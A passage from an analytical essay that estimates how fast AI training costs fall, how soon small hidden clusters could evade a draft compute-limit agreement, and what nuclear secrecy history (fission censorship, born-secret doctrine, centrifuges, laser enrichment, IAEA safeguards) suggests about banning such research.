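For a ban, the difference between large and small runs matters more than either average. A hidden cluster would do small runs, where scale-dependent methods help least. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold saving at 10^25. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be about 3-fold at 10^24 FLOP, the draft agreement's upper limit, and 1.8-fold at 10^22. A regulator who relied on the saving measured in a frontier company's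 largest run would overestimate how much the same method helped a hidden cluster.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to backslashN, that figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Many of the models took considerably less in total.

Kaplan attributes the growth of capabilities in the past few years mainly to algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's December article. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. Laws in California and New York use that threshold to define frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for 10^25 instead.

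Vladimir Nesov noted that the strongest models, Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and probably Opus 5.5, may be exceptions. The models below the line would then be smaller ones, such as earlier versions of Opus. Some of those may also have been trained on a larger model's outputs, in which case their totals leave out the compute used to train that larger model.

The disclosure covers only how much compute the models took, so estimating a rate of decline requires a comparison with another model. Grok 4, released in July 2025, allows a rough one. It took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a Claude model that matched it with less than 10^26 needed less than a fifth as much. If the first such model came out in February 2026, compute needs had been falling at least 16-fold a year. If it came out in November 2026, the minimum is about threefold. Grok 4 is also open to the same objection as Grok 3, that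 its developer used more compute than a better method would have needed.

Anthropic can need many chips even when its training runs are small. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it to run experiments and produce training data. According to You's estimates, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these totals include the cost of serving customers.

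OpenAI's figures raise the possibility that progress is speeding up. The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found comes from 13 OpenAI models tested on text from the company's own code. Both more compute and better methods lower the loss, so the acceleration doesn't show how much cheaper training has become. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. It expresses doubt about this but notes that the sample of text was small. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that measures of ability have not accelerated as much and that researchers disagree about why.

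### How long a hidden cluster would have to wait

The rates are easier to compare with a concrete case. Suppose someone wants to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today, using the 16 H100s that the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. On the agreement's assumptions, those chips perform about 5 × 10^23 operations a year, so the run would take about 200 years. Fitting it into two years requires a hundredfold saving. If compute needs fall by a factor of *r* each year, the wait for a saving of *S* is:

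years = ln S / ln r

| Yearly fall | Where the rate comes from | Hundredfold saving | Ten-thousandfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | GPT-2 and nanochat, on Byrnes's breakdown | 8.7 years | 17.5 years |
| 3× | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6× | Combined tests, in the 2025 estimate | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16× | Scher's median for catch-up progress | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
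| 60× | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The two years of training are in addition to the wait. At the higher rates of progress, someone who waited a little longer would finish sooner, because at 60-fold a year, waiting two more months halves the training time.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs. The example uses 10^26 FLOP because good models of 2026 took about that much or less, and none of them is superintelligent. If superintelligence would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the last column applies. Each further hundredfold increase in the compute needed lengthens the wait by the same amount. At the higher rates, even a large underestimate of the starting figure adds little time. At sixtyfold a year, an underestimate by a factor of 100 adds 13 months.

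The highest rates in the table probably make the danger look closer than it is. They come from only two years of data, when companies were first adopting reinforcement learning and reasoning, and some of those gains can happen only once. The rates also come from training runs that were mostly much larger than 16 chips could handle. But even a rate near the middle of the table would make the agreement's limits obsolete within one or two American presidential terms, and MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades.

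### Whether costs would keep falling if compute stopped growing

All these rates come from years when AI companies' compute was growing rapidly. Part of the progress may have depended on that growth, since researchers use compute to test their ideas. If so, a limit on chips would slow the fall in training costs even without restrictions on research.

Oliver Habryka suggested in early 2026 that about half of algorithmic progress comes from growing hardware. Habryka thought that without that growth, overall AI progress would slow to about a quarter of its speed, because training runs would stop growing too. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project tested this guess with the project's forecasting model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions. The model's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can do all the coding work of an AI company.

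| Compute for experiments and training | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Stops growing at the start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Stops growing at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

Stopping in 2027 would lengthen three years to twelve, which matches Habryka's guess. Stopping in 2029 would delay the automated coder much less, because by then the companies would have most of the compute needed to build it.

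Lifland also worked through the reasoning by hand. Under the model's assumptions, ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. At the growth rates of early 2026, compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and additional staff for the rest. Algorithmic progress would continue at first and then gradually slow. Over the first twelve years, algorithms might improve at about half the speed they otherwise would.

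Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the dependence even stronger. In their model, compute for experiments is the only thing that limits research. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency *A* and experiment compute *E* grow in proportion:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In the model, λ describes how much extra compute speeds up research, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows half as fast, efficiency also grows half as fast. If compute stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency gradually falls toward zero. When human researchers are added to the model, halving the growth of compute slows the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete by about 45% instead of 50%.

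At half speed, a threefold yearly fall in training costs becomes about 1.7-fold, and every wait for a hundredfold saving doubles, as the last column of the earlier table shows. If the full-speed fall is threefold a year, 16 chips would be enough after 8.4 years instead of 4.2. Controlling hardware alone would therefore gain substantial time, which supports the case for leaving research free. But if the full-speed fall is sixtyfold a year, the wait would be only 2.2 years even at half speed.

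These results come from models and depend heavily on their assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption the possibility that worries Davidson, which is that AI researchers could drive progress without more compute. They call their experimental evidence limited because it comes from only two model families. Lifland's hand calculation also leaves out automation, although the forecasting model includes it. A chip shortage might also push researchers to work harder on efficiency, offsetting part of the slowdown.

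### Data that would narrow the range

The simplest missing number is the training compute of each important model. Scher had to leave out most of the leading companies' models for lack of good estimates, and "most were under 10^26" is too imprecise to replace them. Companies could report a total for each model, split into pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model that learned from another's outputs, they could also report the compute used to train the teacher model. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a model needed less compute because of a better method or because it learned from another model.

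Companies could also measure savings at a fixed scale. Davidson wants them to publish how their latest methods perform with the previous year's compute. The most useful tests for a ban would be even smaller, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, where the draft agreement sets its limits. Universities could afford to run some of these tests with published methods, but only the companies can test the methods they keep secret.

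Data on how companies divide their compute would help settle the dispute over growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. If several companies reported these figures for a few years, researchers could see whether methods improve more slowly at a company whose experiments have stopped growing. Until then, Lifland's 2.5-fold assumption rests on interviews and surveys.

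One test that requires no new disclosure from the leading companies is the critic's forecast about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which came due on September 29, 2026. If the least compute used to train a matching model by that date was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, Scher's median looks roughly right. If it was more than 10^24 FLOP, catch-up progress was less than fourfold that year, close to the old estimate.

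## How governments controlled nuclear know-how, and what that achieved

If training costs fall as fast as the higher estimates suggest, chip controls alone won't work for long. Supporters of a research ban argue that governments have held back dangerous knowledge before. Eighty-one years after the first atomic bombs, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 or 20 could have them by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025).

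This record supports a research ban only if secrecy explains much of it. Governments kept nuclear research secret, but they also guarded uranium and plutonium, and many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Physicists tried to restrict nuclear research before any government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis, realized in 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy inside atomic nuclei. By 1935 he wanted scientists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and the idea of secrecy alien to science. Szilard had expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

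In December 1938 scientists discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would be possible. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction would probably never happen, so the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought the cautious course was to assume that it would happen.

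On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team, that a cable about secrecy might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy but agreed to accept a majority vote, and the group asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold its papers.

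Szilard's friends then organized a wider agreement. Authors would still submit papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

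Joliot refused because he believed in open science. His team also thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would comply. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Nobody as eminent as Fermi or Bohr had written to support the plan, and an American news release had wrongly reported that a Washington group had already made the French discovery. In April Joliot cabled, "my opinion is to publish now", and the Columbia group gave up the plan.

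Later that month the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then started research programs. The same paper may have helped start Soviet research.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Szilard withheld a paper he had written on reactors. Columbia's George Pegram, after much hesitation, asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would be useful in a reactor. German physicists later got this measurement wrong and chose a rarer material, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Germany also gave its project far fewer resources than the American project had.

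The voluntary system still had a gap. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed toward plutonium, because they hadn't seen its connection to fission research. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated the others privately. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgment of their public spirit. Within weeks the committee was censoring all American fission research, without any government involvement.

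In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin that this silence probably meant they were working on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained much more detailed information, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### Secret from the moment it exists

In August 1945 the US government revealed some of what it had learned in an official history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, partly to show scientists what they could now discuss. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government a monopoly on nuclear technology. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Anyone who disclosed such data to help a foreign country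 faced up to 20 years in prison, and a court could impose the death penalty if the person meant to injure the United States.

Information normally becomes secret when an official classifies it. Restricted data, however, is secret from the moment it exists until the government releases it, no matter who produces it. Under this rule, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine, a physicist who works out something about bomb design at home from library books has created a government secret.

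*On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (Acton, 2016) calls American policy in these years "develop and deny". The United States refused to share nuclear technology even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the first bombs. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies run licensed reactors and let the government share technology with countries that accepted conditions such as inspections. The act kept the category of restricted data, and the Department of Energy (2018) still cites it as the basis for classifying information about nuclear weapons.

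The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and factory tours. When *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, prepared to print his article, the government asked a federal court to stop it. The judge granted a preliminary injunction in March. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that wrongly allowing it could help bring about a nuclear war.

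The injunction held up publication for about six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a researcher found that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had left reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of its library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a computer programmer that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows the government to make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

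Five countries had already tested hydrogen bombs by 1979, so publication came too late to show much about whether this secret was worth keeping. But the case shows how hard it is to enforce secrecy in court when several people can work out the same thing, because suing one of them tells the others they are on the right track.

### Three physicists and a library

More than a decade before that case, the US government had tested how well secrecy protected the design of a simpler bomb. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the question of which country would get the bomb next. The laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon that would give a small nation real influence abroad. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the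 following year.

They could read only unclassified publications, but they had unclassified technical help and could use the laboratory's computers. They still needed security clearances, because anything they invented would be classified as soon as they invented it. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" could not give them hints.

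The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year, but it took three, with about three person-years of work. In April 1967 the laboratory held a "hypothetical test" of the design, and the physicists then briefed officials around the country without knowing whether their bomb would have worked. According to the National Security Archive, the weapons designer James Frank told them afterward that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima.

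Three inexperienced people had recreated, from public sources, what secrecy was supposed to protect. But they knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not, and they had two decades of published physics to draw on. Frank also put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it.

The three people who produced the design also never had to make anything. By the experiment's estimates, the plants to produce plutonium would cost about $60 million to build, or roughly $600 million today, and would need several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive concludes that obtaining fissile material is still the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

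The secrecy may still have been useful. A written design leaves out practical skills that people learn by working alongside experienced colleagues, and Frank thought these were much harder to pass on than blueprints. The Department of Energy still withholds most of the experiment's final report, including the list of public sources the physicists used. The National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of official documents, finds it hard to fault the view that bomb designs deserve special protection.

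### How centrifuges spread

Fissile material is harder to get than a weapon design, so knowledge of how to produce the material is the more valuable secret. The most important method today uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium isotope from the heavier one. A centrifuge plant uses much less power than the enrichment plants of the 1940s and is easier to hide.

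The United States worked on centrifuges during the war but gave up in 1944 because the machines kept breaking down. In the early 1950s Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist whom the Soviet Union held as a prisoner of war, got them to work with the help of colleagues. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, draws on research by the nuclear scientist Scott Kemp to explain that Zippe's group solved the problem through better engineering with prewar techniques, not by discovering a great secret.

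The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956, and he traveled around Europe and the United States showing people how to build gas centrifuges. He spent part of 1958 and 1959 at the University of Virginia on a project that seems to have been entirely unclassified.

American officials had already been uneasy about centrifuges. In 1954, while the Western Allies still controlled West German industry, Brazil tried to buy three from a German company. The State Department had the sale blocked, although those machines would have taken many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, traces how this instinct became policy. In February 1960 a contractor, Union Carbide, reported to the US Atomic Energy Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build. It estimated how long three groups of countries would need to produce bomb material:

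| Type of country | Examples in the report | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | About 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | About 6.5 years |
| Non-industrial, with outside help | Cuba, Egypt | About 8 years |

The commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that secrecy would work, since a country like Switzerland could develop centrifuges whenever it liked, but he thought it was "worth trying". In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached a "gentlemen's agreement" to classify the technology. The talks leaked to a trade publication and then to the front page of the *New York Times*, which drew public attention to centrifuges.

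Wellerstein argues that classification restricted American researchers while Europeans worked more freely. By late 1966, only 495 Americans had ever been cleared for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. But Burr's documents show that the Germans and Dutch soon imposed secrecy as well.

In the best-known leak, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, stole centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s and took them home. His network later supplied Iran and North Korea. Even with the designs, Pakistan had to buy equipment secretly from foreign companies, and it needed most of a decade to enrich uranium for a bomb. That is close to Union Carbide's estimates for countries starting without stolen plans.

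Countries could also acquire nuclear know-how without stealing it. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing tools became good enough to make centrifuges.

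Centrifuge secrecy therefore did not stop the technology from spreading, but it may have delayed it. Fifteen years passed between the agreement and Khan's theft, though nobody knows how many countries would have enriched uranium by then if Zippe's successors had kept publishing. The controls also began only after researchers had openly solved the main problems, so they are a poor test of what earlier secrecy could have done.

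### Laser enrichment

Research on laser enrichment is the closest nuclear parallel to research on cheaper AI training. In principle, lasers can separate uranium isotopes in less space and with less energy than centrifuges. Scientists have worked on this since the 1970s, and people who worry about nuclear weapons have long feared that it would make enrichment cheap and easy to hide.

Laser enrichment of uranium has mostly been difficult so far. The American program cost more than $2 billion over 27 years before its managers abandoned it in 1999. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had been developing its own process, SILEX, since 1992. The American enrichment company USEC bought rights to it in 1996, and a treaty between the two governments allowed the technology to move to the United States.

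In June 2001 the US government applied the born secret doctrine to this private research. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) classified parts of the process as restricted data. Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy, reported that the owners would not contest the decision. A company that hopes to profit from a process has its own reasons to hide the details from competitors, so the case is weak evidence of how a university scientist who wanted to publish would react.

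The government has rarely done this. A 1998 rule reserves such decisions for the secretary or deputy secretary of energy. Secrecy News first called SILEX the only such case, then issued a correction after the head of the classification office recalled at least one other, which also involved laser enrichment.

USEC gave up on SILEX in 2003, but General Electric took over the rights in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied to build a commercial plant in North Carolina. In November 2010 the American Physical Society petitioned the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change its licensing rules so that anyone who wanted to build an enrichment plant, or a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, would have to assess whether the project could help nuclear weapons spread. The society warned that some new methods could be "game changers", cheaper and harder to detect. It also worried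 that commercial success would encourage other countries to try them.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the plant in September 2012 and turned down the petition the following year. Its *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) gives several reasons for turning it down. Companies lack the intelligence needed for a useful assessment, and other parts of the government already do this work. The State Department, for instance, assessed SILEX in 1999, before the technology came to the United States. The commission's existing rules on security and secrecy also reduce the risk. Finally, the commission knew of no enrichment technology that would allow a plant too small to detect. The North Carolina site, for example, would cover nearly 100 acres, with a main building of about 600,000 square feet.

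The point about size is weak because a commercial plant serves many power stations, while a government that wanted a few bombs would need much less capacity. An assessment of one transfer from Australia also doesn't settle whether a profitable plant would inspire imitators. Acton, who follows the case closely, writes that nobody in the US government seriously weighed the technology's costs and benefits. The company commissioned its own study, but it was reportedly only seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

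The commission wrote that restricting inquiry into the feasibility of scientific concepts was neither its role nor within its capabilities. The American Physical Society's *APS Disappointed in NRC Rejection of Petition Urging Barriers to Proliferation* (2013) noted that nearly 2,400 people had written in support of the petition, though by the commission's count most had sent an identical email.

The joint venture never built the North Carolina plant. The venture's successor has since applied to build one in Kentucky, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Announces Opportunity to Request a Hearing on Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility*. If laser enrichment has not yet made bombs easier to build, the main reason seems to be that the technology is hard to make work. Government restraint had little to do with it, since American agencies spent decades funding the technology.

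### What the IAEA can do about research

Steven Byrnes offered laser enrichment as a counterexample to Oliver Habryka's claim about the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and research into cheaper weapons. Byrnes expects that the authorities would visit anyone who openly set out to build a laser system for bomb material, but not anyone doing the earlier basic research. His former PhD supervisor wrote a book in the 1980s with a chapter on separating isotopes by laser. The chapter suggested directions for future research without mentioning that the research might be dangerous.

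The agency's own rules mostly support Byrnes. Its inspectors traditionally checked nuclear material, and most research involves none. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed a secret Iraqi weapons program that inspectors had missed, the agency drew up a stronger agreement for countries to adopt. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) covers research as follows:

| Research that uses no nuclear material | What a country must tell the agency |
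|---|---|
| Fuel cycle research that the government funds, authorizes or controls | Where it takes place, with a general description |
| Private research specifically on enrichment, reprocessing or certain wastes | The same, but the country need only make "every reasonable effort" |
| Official plans for the next ten years | General plans, including planned research |
| Theoretical or basic scientific research | Nothing |

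Reprocessing means extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to visit the places where declared research happens, but they can't stop the research or prevent its publication. The protocol's list of research topics doesn't include bomb design. Acton explains that older inspection agreements also let countries carry out any nuclear activity, as long as they declare all nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Countries can also decline the protocol. In 2014 it was in force in 118 of the 184 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty members that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

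US law goes further than the IAEA. Anyone in the United States who makes a discovery useful for producing fissile material must report it to the Department of Energy, unless they have applied for a patent. The department then tells them what they must keep secret. So Byrnes is right that basic research is legal, but an American scientist who found a cheap enrichment method might not be allowed to publish it. Habryka agreed that Byrnes's account was roughly right.

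Habryka can still make a narrower claim, because governments have discouraged people from turning nuclear research into weapons, and national secrecy laws have kept some results out of print. But the IAEA did not discourage weapons work by restricting research, and no international body has the power to forbid research because it might one day make bombs cheap.

### Secrecy or control of material

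The IAEA's real strength is in tracking material. Uranium doesn't disappear in an enrichment plant, so inspectors can compare what enters with what leaves:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

If the two sides of the accounts differ by more than measurement error, someone may have removed material. Acton compares this kind of inspection to a burglar alarm. It can't stop a government from building a bomb, but it makes others more likely to find out in time to respond. These accounts can't reveal that someone has copied a design, because copying removes no material.

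Inspections have a mixed record. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret program before 1991. They caught North Korea breaking its agreement years before its first test, but other governments still failed to prevent the test. Even so, Acton finds it hard to deny that inspections helped keep nuclear weapons from spreading as fast as nuclear technology. More than 70 countries now have significant nuclear activities, about eight times as many as have nuclear weapons.

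The relative importance of secrecy and material control depends on who wants the bomb. For terrorist groups, control of material is the main obstacle. Experts disagree about whether such a group could build a weapon if it obtained the material, but Acton reports that most think it could not produce the material itself. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that a small team might work out a design, although Selden thought terrorists would need great technical skill and a lot of resources.

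Secrecy probably adds years and expense for a poor or isolated country. Acton estimates that a meaningful enrichment program costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even with stolen designs. Kemp thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because their governments could not run a research program well, and each missing piece of knowledge makes that weakness worse.

Neither explanation works for industrial countries. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges, so they could have learned to make bomb material, and they had scientists capable of designing a weapon, but both stopped short of building one. Kemp attributes this to their security and trade ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, and to a shared belief that responsible countries do without them. Most countries that got past the secrecy did not build a bomb, which suggests that secrecy is not the main reason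 so few countries have one.

These causes are hard to separate, because governments used all of them at once. Secrecy may have mattered most in the 1940s and 1950s, before the technology spread, when a delay of a few years gave governments time to set up inspections and negotiate treaties. Kemp wants governments to reduce the threats that make a bomb attractive to countries that can now build centrifuges on their own, and to make sure leaders there who seek one are "vilified, instead of worshipped".

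## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Few countries have nuclear weapons, mostly because fissile material is hard to make and most governments chose not to build a bomb. Secrecy also slowed their spread somewhat. The table compares seven features that affect whether similar controls could hold back cheap AI training.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
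|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Thousands of advanced chips | Mostly, while training stays expensive |
| Know-how without that input | A design on paper but no bomb | Methods that reduce the number of chips needed | Poorly |
| Copying the finished product | Each bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone who has the weights can copy the file | No |
| Civilian and commercial value | Electricity, medicine, research | Uses in nearly every industry | Partly |
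| People with the knowledge | Hundreds of thousands with some access, bound by secrecy laws | Tens of thousands of specialists, many free to publish | Partly |
| Visibility of violations | Bomb tests and large plants are easy to spot, small centrifuge plants harder | Large clusters are easy to spot, small ones and research harder | For large sites |
| Demonstrated danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No comparable disaster | No |

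### Materials, copies and people

Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect. Sastry and colleagues note that each of the dual-use goods controlled by the main group of nuclear exporting countries has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder than uranium to detect at a border.

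The AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no real equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up in chipmaking. It also argues that export controls can slow a technology's spread but not stop it, and that better algorithms could make the best chips less necessary. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, requires fissile material no matter what physicists publish.

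Once a developer has trained a model, the comparison fails completely. A country that has built one bomb needs more material for the next, but copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, other countries can fairly easily notice large movements of reactors, fuel or centrifuges across borders, but can do very little about an openly released model.

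Cheap training is in one way more dangerous than cheap bomb material, because a trained model can be copied. If fifty groups could afford to train a dangerous model, everyone could get one as soon as a single group published its weights or had them stolen.

A ban on AI research would also sacrifice more benefits than nuclear secrecy did. The AI Frontiers essay points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. It adds that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's standing, while AI becomes more valuable gradually. That makes it harder to say where the danger begins, though the essay acknowledges that superintelligence might be an exception.

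Uranium enrichment is a matter of degree, like AI capability, yet governments still drew lines. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, material at 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90%. Making reactor fuel already involves most of the work of making weapons material, so inspectors watch civilian plants closely. But while physicists know what enrichment a bomb needs, nobody knows how capable a model has to be before people lose control of it, so any limit on AI would be based on a guess.

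The number of people who hold the knowledge may matter less than whether they have agreed to keep it secret. By late 1966, more than 500,000 Americans were cleared for nuclear weapons information, far more than the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences. Most of those Americans could not have designed a bomb, but all of them had accepted a duty of secrecy, whereas AI researchers have built careers on publishing.

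Supporters of a ban can do the least about the last row of the table. After August 1945, nobody had to argue that atomic bombs could destroy cities. Superintelligence doesn't exist, and experts disagree about whether it would be catastrophic. Supporters can reply that waiting for a demonstration makes sense only if humanity survives to learn from it, and that superintelligence might cause extinction. That is a good reason not to demand the same kind of proof, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

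### Cheaper training as cheaper enrichment

Researchers have matched the two technologies in two main ways. Sastry and colleagues compare training to uranium enrichment. A chip processing data resembles a centrifuge processing uranium, a data center resembles an enrichment plant, and the result can be safe or dangerous depending on how far the process goes. They borrow the idea of "breakout time", the shortest time in which a country could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The same equation works for both technologies:

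breakout time = work needed / (number of machines × work per machine per year)

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, and a basic centrifuge does about one unit a year, so 5,000 centrifuges would need about a year. For AI, the comparable work is training compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 6,300 H100s running at half of full speed for a year. A method that cut the compute tenfold would let the same chips finish in about five weeks, or let 630 chips finish in a year.

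Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare chips to fissile material. They argue that uranium was central to atomic power and that chips now have similar strategic importance. On this comparison, making training cheaper is like reducing the amount of uranium needed for each bomb.

Taken literally, that is an improvement in bomb design. The Hiroshima bomb used about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, and later designs needed far less. But the design secrets that governments guarded most closely, and that the Nth Country Experiment largely recreated, concerned how to make a bomb work at all. Someone who learns them still faces the same shortage of material. Cheaper training makes the shortage itself less of an obstacle, as cheaper enrichment would. Better bomb design can also save only so much material, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount. Training presumably has a minimum too, but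 nobody knows what it is.

Both comparisons therefore suggest that the long secrecy around bomb designs is little evidence of whether a ban on research into cheaper training would work. Centrifuges and laser enrichment are better precedents, but less encouraging ones. Secrecy at most delayed centrifuges, and technical difficulty did more than any rule to hold back laser enrichment.

The match with enrichment is still imperfect. Once engineers have decided how enriched the product and the waste should be, the amount of separative work is fixed, and they can make progress only by building and installing better machines. A better training method reduces the amount of work itself, and it can run on chips people already own. If such a method appeared in a journal, every hidden cluster in the world could become more powerful within weeks without its owners buying anything. This gives governments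 more reason to restrict AI research than they had to restrict enrichment research, but it also leaves inspectors with fewer purchases and construction sites to look for.

### If bombs had needed no rare material

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines the extreme case of cheap enrichment. He asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

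In this alternative history, Leo Szilard discovers the trick in the 1930s and wants to keep it secret. Few other physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the government has to close university physics departments and force out staff and students without saying why. Some of them work out the reason and tell their friends. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret, spies carry it abroad, or foreign scientists discover it themselves.

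The government could try to control the materials instead. Metal is too common to eliminate, but police could confiscate glass, batteries and magnets. Bostrom thinks governments might find the will to try this after a few cities had been destroyed. Enforcement would require paid informants, constant surveillance and frequent raids on homes, and police might execute people on the spot for having forbidden materials. This is the optimistic scenario; in the pessimistic one, societies fight nuclear civil wars until nobody has the means to build another bomb.

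The story shows how much depended on the difficulty of making fissile material. Bostrom's own conclusion is that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Simple arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose *n* groups can build a weapon, and each has an independent probability *p* of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

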